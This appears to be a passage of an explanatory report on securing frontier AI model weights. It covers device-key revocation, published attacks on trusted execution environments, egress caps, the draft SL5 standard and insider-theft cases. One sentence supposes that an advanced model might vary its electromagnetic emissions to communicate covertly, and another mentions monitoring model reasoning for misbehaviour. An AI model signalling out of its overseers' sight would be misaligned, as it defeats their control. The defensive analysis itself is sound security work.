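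### How disc players exclude a leaked key

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects films on Blu-ray discs, is the best-known use of distinct device keys to shut out compromised devices. Its designers had a harder problem than an AI developer does, because a disc player may never go online to receive notice that another player's keys have leaked. Manufacturers therefore have to make each new disc so that every player except the compromised one can open it.

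AACS does this with a method from Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2001), *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. The paper's simpler scheme, called complete subtree, illustrates the method. Suppose there are eight players, numbered 1 to 8. They form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four, and those form one group of eight. Each player, pair and larger group has its own key, which makes 15 keys. Each player holds four of these keys, one for itself and one for each of the three groups it belongs to.

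If no keys have leaked, the disc maker encrypts the film's key once, for the group of eight. Now suppose player 3's keys become public. That includes the key for all eight players, so the disc maker can't use it any more. It encrypts the film's key three times instead:

- for player 4 alone
- for the pair 1 and 2
- for the group of four, 5 to 8

Those three groups contain all seven good players, and player 3 has none of their keys. If r of N players are excluded, this scheme needs at most about r × log₂(N/r) groups.

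Naor, Naor and Lotspiech's other scheme, subset difference, is the one AACS adopted. It has keys for groups such as "all eight except player 3", so excluding one player takes a single group. For r excluded players it never needs more than 2r − 1 groups, however many players there are. In exchange, each player has to store more secret values. These are the figures for 1,048,576 devices:

| Scheme | Secrets stored in each device | Groups needed to exclude one device | Groups needed to exclude 1,024 devices |
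|---|---|---|---|
| One separate key per device | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,047,552 |
| Complete subtree | 21 | 20 | At most 10,240 |
| Subset difference | 211 | 1 | At most 2,047 |

AACS needed its revocation system almost immediately. In early 2007, people extracted keys from software players on home computers and published them. The licensing body excluded the compromised players from new discs, so their users had to install updates. By the end of May, a key for the new discs was public too. Anyone with the old keys could still decrypt films already in the shops, because nobody could change those discs.

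Most AI developers don't need the tree. Their servers have to contact a key service to load the weights, and the service can withhold the key from a chip the developer no longer trusts. The tree would be useful if a developer sent encrypted models to machines that stay offline, such as those on a customer's premises or in a closed government network. With either the key service or the tree, the developer has to find out which chip leaked before the next release.

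### Every device decrypts the same model

Excluding a player protects only films released afterward. That is acceptable to a film studio, which releases new films all year and earns much of its money from each one early on. An AI developer may have only one or two models that a serious thief wants, and each chip or group of chips that runs such a model decrypts the same weights. Separate keys protect the other devices and future releases, but not a model that somebody has already copied.

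Giving each device its own key also doesn't reduce the number of places where a thief can try to steal the weights. The chance of a leak grows with that number, whether the machines use one key or a thousand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, makes the same point about operators. Running a program with several operators makes its results easier to trust, because an honest operator can notice a wrong answer. But if the program has to keep a secret, each additional operator is "another single point of failure".

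A developer could encrypt each accelerator's portion of the weights under a different key, so that a thief who broke into one accelerator would get only a fragment of the model. A flaw in the accelerators' design, or a compromise of the program that coordinates them, could still expose the whole model.

A developer that can't prevent a leak may still be able to trace it. AACS allows a studio to put several versions of some short scenes on a disc, and different players decrypt different versions. Ten scenes with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, so a pirated copy narrows the search to a small share of players. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech designed their scheme for tracing as well as revocation.

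Weights can carry such marks because changing them slightly barely changes the model's answers. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2019) added a different fingerprint to each recipient's weights, designed so that recipients who combined their copies could still be identified. The tests used small image-recognition networks, and adding a fingerprint took further training, which would be more of a burden with a frontier model. A developer would also want to know that the mark survives any changes a thief makes to the file.

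A marked copy has probably already leaked. After the Mistral leak of 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the copy carried a watermark and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He didn't say whether the company had used the watermark to trace the leak. A mark is most likely to deter people like that employee, who receive the weights legitimately. It is less likely to deter an intelligence service, because the developer can't examine a stolen copy that the service keeps to itself.

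### Foreshadow and anonymous attestation

The key service relies on attestations being impossible to forge, but researchers have forged them more than once.

In 2018 two teams independently found a flaw in Intel's SGX, an early form of confidential computing. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) reported in *Foreshadow* that the flaw exposed the contents of enclaves and the machine's private attestation key. They used that key to convince a remote party that a program they controlled was running in a genuine enclave, when it was actually running outside SGX. An attack would probably have left no trace in ordinary logs.

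A privacy feature spread the damage beyond the one machine. Intel had designed SGX attestations so that nobody could link them to the chip that signed them, which stopped websites from using them to track people. But this also prevented verifiers from singling out a forger. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that one compromised machine was enough "to erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem". The blog Computer Architecture Today called SGX hardware a single point of failure for the whole system, because Intel's own attestation software ran in the enclaves it was meant to vouch for.

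Fixing Foreshadow required updates to processors, operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes Intel's process for restoring trust after such a flaw. The process depends on everyone concerned installing the updates, so that verifiers can tell repaired machines from the rest. This can work well for software. In 2025, Google reviewed a newer Intel technology, TDX, and found several vulnerabilities. Intel says later versions fix all of them.

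### TEE.fail and the limits of a repair

In October 2025, researchers announced a physical attack on the server chips that current confidential computing relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust status, and could use those keys to sign false attestations for unprotected work.

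Nvidia's accelerators were also affected, though the researchers hadn't broken into one. The accelerators' attestation relies on the protected virtual machines of Intel and AMD processors, SecurityWeek reported. Chuang and colleagues ran AI work outside any protection and still passed Nvidia's check, partly by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside one of AMD's protected virtual machines.

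Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the protection it promised. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that an update can't change the part of the chip responsible. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

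The makers' position is reasonable for a company that trusts its data centre, but it is a problem for a developer aiming for RAND's top levels, SL4 and SL5, where RAND wants enclaves to be protected against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's processors can't currently provide that protection alone, so the developer has to add guards, locks and checks on the people who handle the servers.

Because each chip has its own key, Intel could respond quickly in one case. The researchers had set up an automated service that used a genuine Intel key to produce false attestations, and in November 2025 Intel added that key to its revocation list. But revocation protects only verifiers that download the new list. A sample checking tool that the researchers distributed with their service used an old stored copy and kept accepting the forgeries.

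Shen and Qin later showed, in 2026, that software alone could expose the root secret of AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with AMD's current form of protection, without physical access. Someone with that secret can sign as any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released, so an update can't restore trust in that chip. They reported the first part of the problem to AMD on 6 January, and AMD issued a security brief after agreeing to a publication date of 12 May. They reported the second part on 8 April.

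Each Milan chip has a different root secret, and the researchers had to extract it from each chip separately. But if a key service accepts every genuine chip of that generation, an attacker may need the secret from only one chip to deceive it, and can buy that chip second-hand.

### Checking whose chip it is

A key service can avoid much of this by accepting only chips on an approved list. It will then reject a forged statement signed with a key from somebody else's computer, even if that computer is genuine. The attacker has to compromise one of the developer's own machines, which should be behind several locked doors. Separate keys give the protection that Schneier's rule describes only when the service enforces such a list.

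Most of the remedies proposed since TEE.fail do this in some form. AMD can give a cloud company keys that show a machine belongs to it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposed a format for a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel already supplies software for making such statements, according to Sakurai.

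Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, covers machines from several makers. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate containing the chip's unique number, and the key service checks that number against the one in the attestation. In tests this added about five milliseconds. The owner can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai tested the scheme on Arm only in an emulator because no suitable Arm hardware was available.

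A certificate of ownership is reliable only if the owner keeps the machines physically secure. Sakurai excludes attackers who can get at the organisation's own machines, whether through bad management or tampering before delivery. The Ritual engineer's survey similarly concluded that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft still have to trust the operator, even with attestation. At the time, Google's standard protected machines didn't carry a signed statement that they were in a Google data centre, though work on one was reportedly under way.

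The engineer thought that large data centres were hard to enter and that a physical attack on one would be hard to keep quiet. But a government could order the operator to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. Lists of approved machines don't protect against such an order, because the operator's machines are on them.

### Protection for weights in memory

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to work alongside confidential computing. AI software normally lays out a model's weights in long, regular blocks, so someone who obtains the raw contents of an accelerator's memory can identify the weights. CloakLM scatters and reorders them, and only the software serving the model has the record of where they are. It needs no new hardware and ran at close to normal speed with two families of open models.

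Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM doesn't protect a server if an attacker controls its operating system, because the attacker can then read the record as well. It is most useful where confidential computing is missing, or where someone could read an accelerator's memory directly. It is a modest addition to a developer's defences, but the developer can install it now.

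The sealed module that ranked eighth in Gekker and colleagues' survey is much more ambitious. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant box, with only a narrow interface for requests and answers. It would have no operating system or drivers, which would leave far less for an attacker to exploit. Gekker and colleagues cited estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against leading states, and thought the complete module was probably several years from production. Even a finished module would not prevent someone from training an imitation of the model on its answers.

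### What the devices still share

Chips with separate keys still share a maker. The key service uses the maker's root certificate to check which signing keys are genuine, so anyone who could sign with the maker's private root key could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist, much as DigiNotar's intruder issued certificates for Google. Sakurai also notes that the maker knows each chip's attestation key or the secret it comes from. If the maker keeps those secrets in one place, much as RSA kept its SecurID seeds, its records would be worth more to a thief than any one chip.

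Gekker and colleagues wrote that key management in today's systems "defaults to the hardware vendor", and that sealed modules may need a different arrangement. The owner could add its own certificates, as in TEE Anchor, so that a forger would need both the maker's key and the owner's. The owner would then have to guard its own root key, but that key covers only one organisation's machines, while the maker's key is shared across the sector.

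Chips also share firmware, so a flaw in the code that measures software or protects the chip's secret affects every chip that runs it. An attacker may then be able to extract each chip's separate secret, with only the time required varying between chips. Accelerators add their own firmware and drivers, and trust in them currently depends partly on the processor beside them.

The devices also share the developer's key service, and an attacker who controls it doesn't need to forge anything. A developer can run separate services for different models and limit each to a few approved machines. It can also require two people to approve any change to the rules. A developer can adopt these measures without depending on a chip maker, and before its accelerators support confidential computing.

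## Compartmentalisation: fewer copies, fewer paths, slower exits

Separate keys and confidential computing protect the weights in each place that holds them, and compartmentalisation can reduce the number of those places. Compartmentalisation means dividing systems, data and staff access so that an intruder who gets into one part does not get into the rest. A developer can delete spare copies of a model, close most of the routes to the remaining copies, and limit how fast data can leave.

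### Why a model is harder to divide than a database

Suppose a company divides the records of ten million customers evenly among fifty separate systems. An intruder who breaks into one of them gets 200,000 records. The company has limited its loss without making any single system harder to break into.

A developer can't limit the loss of a model by splitting it across compartments, because a compartment that serves the model needs all of it. Fifty such compartments would need fifty full copies, and each extra copy raises the risk of theft.

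A developer with several models can still give each one its own compartment, administrators and keys, so that a thief who gets one model doesn't get them all. The developer can also separate the systems that hold the weights from everything that doesn't need them, which is most of what a company does, so that an intruder in the payroll system still has to find a way to the weights. For any one model, compartmentalisation mainly reduces the number of paths to a complete copy and hardly changes how much a successful thief takes.

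### Fewer copies and fewer routes

Deleting a copy of the weights eliminates the risk of theft from the place that held it. The remaining copies are as exposed as before, and a developer can't delete a copy it has forgotten. The developer also needs a backup in case of a fire or a failed disk, so it has to keep at least two copies. Laptops are an obvious place to start deleting. In 2025 Thiergart expected that developers would stop keeping weights on researchers' machines and hold them only in data centres.

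After a developer removes extra copies of the weights, new ones will appear unless something prevents it, because researchers in a hurry put files wherever is convenient. Some developers therefore use technical controls to restrict where anyone can write weights, such as Anthropic's block on cloud storage outside its security perimeter. These controls stop careless copying and some deliberate theft, but not an administrator who can change them or a thief already operating in a permitted location.

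Network segmentation puts barriers between groups of machines, so that a break-in to one group doesn't open a route to all the others. It is weak where traffic has to cross the barriers, which is why DigiNotar's 24 segments failed. Segments also tend to share a login system, which remains a single point of failure. A developer should therefore count the permitted routes to the weights rather than the segments, including routes for backups, monitoring and software updates.

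With the narrow interface that RAND recommended for most staff, someone who steals a password can use the model but can't copy the weights. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview had roughly this kind of access. A narrow interface doesn't prevent distillation, and a flaw in the software behind it could still expose the weights. It also isn't enough for researchers who work on the weights themselves.

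### Slower exits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, gives an example: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that. The limit therefore applies to any method of attack, including those the defenders haven't thought of.

This defence suits weights because the file is enormous and the model's useful output is small. The table shows how long a two-terabyte file would take to copy out at different speeds. The last column assumes defenders have a 2% chance each day of noticing the copying. The figures are illustrative.

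| Cap on outgoing data | Time for two terabytes to leave | Chance that somebody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast connection) | 27 minutes | Close to zero |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 37% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 99% |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compressing a model narrows this margin, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

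The extra time helps only if somebody is watching and acts on what they see. In July 2026, OpenAI began a full investigation about seven weeks after the first signs of trouble with its models. A cap that delayed a thief by 23 days would not have allowed enough time for a response that slow.

How low a developer can set the cap depends on who needs the output. A thousand researchers reading without a break, at four words a second each, need only about 24 kilobytes a second in total. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take more than two and a half years to copy out. But if a public service sends customers 100 billion words a day, its ordinary traffic is about 600 gigabytes a day, which exceeds the size of the model every four days. The developer can't set a tight cap on that service without turning customers away.

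*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes techniques that could help lower the cap on outgoing data. Ordinary language compresses extremely well, and weights are generally harder to compress, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can serve the same number of users under a lower cap. The paper also describes a layered design in which the most capable model never writes to the user. A weaker "gateway" model asks it a limited number of questions and then writes the full answer. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, while a two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. Users would get the weaker model's writing, though, so the design may not suit long and difficult work.

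An egress limit protects only large files. The key that decrypts the weights is a few dozen bytes long and would pass under any practical limit, so the developer has to protect it by other means.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines these measures in one design. SL5 is the highest of the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in RAND's 2024 study. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that has about 100 people on its technical side. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, who don't necessarily endorse the contents. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and mainly covers the measures that take longest to prepare.

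Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state supports them with its infrastructure and access built up over decades. The main intended customer is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and they expect other states to have strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work.

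The design has an outer and an inner compartment. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network. It can include several data centres and ordinary research offices, for example in San Francisco, if every site meets the same physical requirements. Encrypted links join the sites. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device isn't enough to expose the traffic.

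The inner compartments, called Weight Enclaves, hold the models that need this level of protection. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in one building, whereas an enclave in confidential computing is a protected area inside a processor. All work that has to read the weights runs in a Weight Enclave, including training, answering requests and research on the model's internal workings, and everything else runs outside. The machines inside run only software that staff have tested and signed.

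A developer is allowed several Weight Enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware caps the data leaving each one, so theft stays impractical even if nobody detects the attempt. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This closes the easiest route for a remote attacker, but security then depends more on the people who prepare and carry the drives.

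As the standard states, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that needs to leave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. It is safe to assume this when people read the answers, but less so for automated research, in which AI agents can produce text and code far faster than anyone can read. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the busiest systems inside the enclave or sending out less. For example, the protected model could send out only the plan of an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out. They also suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before sending them out. A developer that monitors this reasoning for misbehaviour would then have to do so inside the enclave.

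Isolation from the internet doesn't keep out every attack, because a developer still has to bring in training data, software and hardware. The standard requires a separate staging area where automated tools screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag. The standard acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Accelerators in the enclaves accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer's signing key remains a single point of failure. An attacker with that key would still have to get malicious firmware into an isolated building, which is a considerable obstacle.

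The design also does little for a model on public sale. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, and the standard covers development, training and internal use. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5. For now, a developer that follows the draft would have to keep its most sensitive model internal, or sell a different model from less protected machines. If the two models had the same weights, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, isolating one copy would do little to protect those weights.

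### What takes years to build

A developer could delete spare copies within a week, but a shielded building would take longer to put up. The standard bases its physical requirements on the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound. The room can have windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. They can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

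Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, and a capable attacker outside the building may be able to learn something from them. The building therefore needs shielding, and the racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own. The specification for the racks requires a 100-decibel reduction across a wide range of frequencies, which lets through one ten-billionth of the signal's power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary these emissions to communicate.

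Chips may take even longer. The standard requires accelerators that can keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt what they send each other and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features into the silicon, so developers have to ask for them years before buying the chips. According to the standard, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators don't yet meet all of these requirements.

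The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, warns that on the present course developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead researcher of RAND's 2024 study, instead calls for a national programme.

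The draft is still missing important details, including a figure for the egress cap and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and leaves open whether that gives real assurance compared with a government inspection. A company under pressure to start using an expensive building has a reason to certify it leniently.

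### Research know-how

The weights are a single file, which a developer can put in a guarded place. The knowledge of how to make a better model is much harder to contain. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and states that such insights "generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact". They are in source code, documents, messages and people's heads.

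An insight's value has little to do with its size. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An egress limit can't prevent such leaks. The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights, and the experts RAND consulted considered human approaches highly feasible even for weak attackers.

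Stolen know-how and stolen weights are also useful to different thieves. A stolen model is ready to run, but a stolen training method is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has those can use the method in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival state with good engineers but a limited supply of chips might well therefore prefer the method to the model.

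Compartmentalisation is the central principle of the RAND report. In one respect it works better for know-how than for weights, because a developer can give each team only the part of a method it needs, so that few people know the whole. The drawback is that it affects many people. RAND proposes five security levels for know-how, parallel to those for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of information and divided networks. The top two may require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and RAND expects them to disrupt research more than the equivalent protection for weights.

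Somebody who has a model's weights can work out some of the insights used to build it, so RAND treats adequate security for the weights as a precondition for protecting those insights. A developer may still choose a different security level for each. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights, because it considers the weights the more likely target.

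### Separate offices at OpenAI and Meta

Some developers have begun to divide their buildings as well as their networks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI also keeps its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so these details are plausible but hard to check.

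OpenAI had started compartmentalising earlier. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarises a previous *Financial Times* report on the company's "information tenting", which limited who could see sensitive algorithms and discuss projects in shared spaces. OpenAI had also installed fingerprint scanners and moved some of its technology to computers with no internet connection. One complaint in the report was that staff had access to either everything or nothing, which suggests the compartments were too coarse, since an employee who needs one item then gets all of them.

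Turnstiles and closed meeting rooms mostly protect know-how. They keep visitors and other teams from overhearing conversations or reading screens, but the weights are normally in a data centre elsewhere. They help protect the weights when the closed area contains computers with special access to them. Constantin's article doesn't mention whether the closed areas at OpenAI or Meta contain such computers.

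### The cost to research and safety work

Critics object that research depends on people sharing ideas and trying things quickly, and that compartments hinder both. Thiergart made this objection herself in her 2025 talk, before the standard came out. She said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and she doubted that developers could persuade their best engineers to move to the desert to be near a data centre.

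The draft standard partly answers this objection by limiting the strictest rules to a small area. Researchers can work from offices in a city, on the outer network. Experiments that AI models design and run don't need full human review first if they run on confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves. A developer can also postpone most of the disruption by preparing the buildings and hardware now and activating the full restrictions only when it judges that its models need them.

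The restrictions still greatly hinder work inside the enclaves. The standard bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't type a few lines, look at the result and try something else. Each program must be tested and signed before it runs. Training across distant sites may become impossible because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only on physical media. The paper proposes one speculative workaround, in which several sites train separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. It also invites better ideas, and evidence on whether long-distance links could be secure enough.

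Safety research could suffer more than most other work. Researchers who look inside a model for signs of deception need its weights, and their work is exploratory, so the ban on interactive coding affects them directly. They can develop their methods on weaker models outside the enclave, but a dangerous trait may appear only in the strongest one. External researchers would find it even harder to get access. The draft doesn't require it, but a developer could reduce the harm by building good tools for this research into the enclave from the start and by giving safety staff priority in the queue for testing and signing.

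However, a developer loses less by working offline than most companies would, because it can run its own AI models inside the isolated network. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an internet forum post, argues that waiting until security becomes critical would hurt productivity much more than starting early, since engineers would then have to use whatever the company could put together in a hurry. That seems right for buildings and networks, though six months is a short time for researchers to learn a new way of working.

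The actual effect of an air gap on researchers' productivity is unknown. The task force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors published by MATS, a research training programme. The team is also seeking recruits for projects that include measuring this effect, according to another MATS page, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

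## Insider-risk controls

Some engineers, administrators and researchers need access to the weights, however carefully a developer divides its networks. An insider may steal the weights for money, out of conviction, or because someone has threatened their family. An intruder using an insider's stolen password exposes the weights just as much, even if the insider has done nothing wrong. Developers use insider-risk controls to make both kinds of compromise less likely and to limit what one compromised person can do alone.

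### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Both leaks of model weights that RAND counted began with people outside the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Each approved researcher could keep a complete copy on a computer that Meta didn't control, so Meta's passwords, networks and monitoring didn't protect those copies.

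The Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access and appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive described it as an old model.

The Meta and Mistral leaks are weak evidence about how well a frontier developer protects a model it means to keep private, because neither company lost a closely guarded secret. Later in 2023, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, and Mistral releases many of its models the same way.

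### The Ding case at Google

No employee of a frontier developer is publicly known to have stolen model weights. The best-documented thefts by staff involve other secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department doesn't mention model weights in its description of the stolen secrets.

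While taking the documents, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began setting up his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a state-sponsored program to attract talent to Shanghai. But the judge saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had links to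 the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Unless the appeal succeeds, he stands convicted of stealing trade secrets but not of espionage.

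Google detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but too late to keep the documents, since the uploads continued for about eleven months. An egress limit would hardly have helped because the files were so small.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors have accused an engineer on OpenAI's product team of hiding a thumb-sized circuit board and a microphone behind a television in an executive meeting room, but the accusation is still unproven. An OpenAI security team found the device during a routine sweep on 30 September 2026, two days after he allegedly put it there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

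The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) also reports that prosecutors said the Saudi government had originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence replied that this man was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. A judge had already ordered the engineer held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

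OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Neither the company nor the FBI has found evidence that the engineer leaked any information, and his lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not charged him with sharing trade secrets.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers took the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access. That may be good advice in general, but it only partly fits this case. If the allegation is true, the engineer needed a few minutes in a meeting room, and stricter file permissions would not have prevented that. Separated offices might have stopped him, and the sweep limited any recording to about two days.

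### Vetting

Vetting means checking people before they get access, and preferably again afterwards. A developer can confirm an applicant's identity, speak to former employers, look for a criminal record and ask about outside interests. Identity is a sensible place to start, because Constantin reported that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that applicants using false identities had already targeted it and that it expected more. Anthropic has also recruited people from the US intelligence community for jobs that include monitoring its own staff, and OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

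Pre-employment screening can't detect a decision that someone makes years later. Ding had been at Google for three years when he began taking documents, while a Chinese start-up was trying to hire him. The engineer in the OpenAI case had lived in the United States since 2011, studied computer science at MIT and worked at Meta for five years. Whether or not he is guilty, his background would probably have appealed to most employers. Later checks can help, particularly a duty to declare outside jobs. Ding was secretly acting as chief executive of his own company while Google employed him.

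Screening wrongly flags many honest applicants for each spy it catches, because spies are rare. Suppose one applicant in a thousand is a spy, and a screening process catches 80% of spies but also flags 2% of honest applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, it flags eight of the ten spies and about 200 honest people. A developer that rejects everyone flagged will turn away about 25 honest applicants for each spy it stops, and two spies will still pass the screening.

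### Fewer permissions, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that his current work requires. Its value follows from the same arithmetic as the number of copies. Suppose that 100 people can each reach the weights alone, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of at least one compromised person is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5%

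These numbers are again only illustrative. If the developer cuts the list to 20 people, the risk falls to about 2%. If it keeps all 100 but vets them well enough to halve each person's risk, the risk falls only to 4.9%. The developer can also verify that the list is shorter, whereas nobody can measure whether vetting has made the staff twice as trustworthy.

Permissions tend to accumulate because people keep their old access when they change teams, or get access for one urgent job and never give it up. With time-limited access, an engineer requests access to a particular model for a particular task, and the permission expires after a few hours. The engineer has to ask again next time. If each person needs access for four hours a week, a thief who steals a password at a random moment has about a 2.4% chance of finding that person's access active.

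That figure is less reassuring against a thief who can wait for the engineer's next session, or a dishonest engineer who can request access. The developer therefore has to count everyone who could get access by asking, as well as those who have it now.

### Monitoring what people do

Activity monitoring means recording who opens, copies or changes sensitive files and looking for anything unusual. It works best where normal behaviour is predictable. Almost nobody has a reason to copy a whole model to a new destination, so an alert for that should produce few false alarms. Document theft is harder to spot, since an engineer may read hundreds of pages a week for good reasons. This may partly explain why Ding's uploads went on for so long.

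The records must also be kept where administrators cannot change or delete them. Otherwise, the employee best placed to steal the weights can also delete the evidence.

Monitoring can become very intrusive. Forlini reported that, according to the FBI's complaint, the OpenAI engineer spent more than a month planning with ChatGPT and an internal AI agent. If that is true, OpenAI might have found signs of the plan weeks before its sweep, but only by examining what its employees typed to an AI system. Staff also use such systems for drafts, half-formed criticisms and medical worries. A developer gets most of the security benefit for weights by closely monitoring the few systems that store them, without reading everyone's conversations.

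### Two-party authorisation

Two-party authorisation prevents anyone from completing a sensitive action alone. If an engineer asks to copy a model to a new cluster, the system holds the request until a second authorised person, using separate credentials, has reviewed and approved it. The key service releases the key only after that approval. Software has to enforce the rule, because a written policy won't stop somebody who has decided to break it. The rule also hinders an outside hacker who has stolen one employee's password.

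A thief now needs at least two compromised people. With n people who each have an independent chance p of being compromised, the chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance of having no compromised people and the chance of having exactly one. For 100 people, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the result is about 0.46%, roughly a twentieth of the original 9.5%. The table compares this with some variations.

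| Who can get at the weights | Chance per year that a thief could do so |
|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 9.5% |
| Any one of 20 people | 2.0% |
| Any two of 100 people | 0.46% |
| Any two of 20 people | 0.019% |
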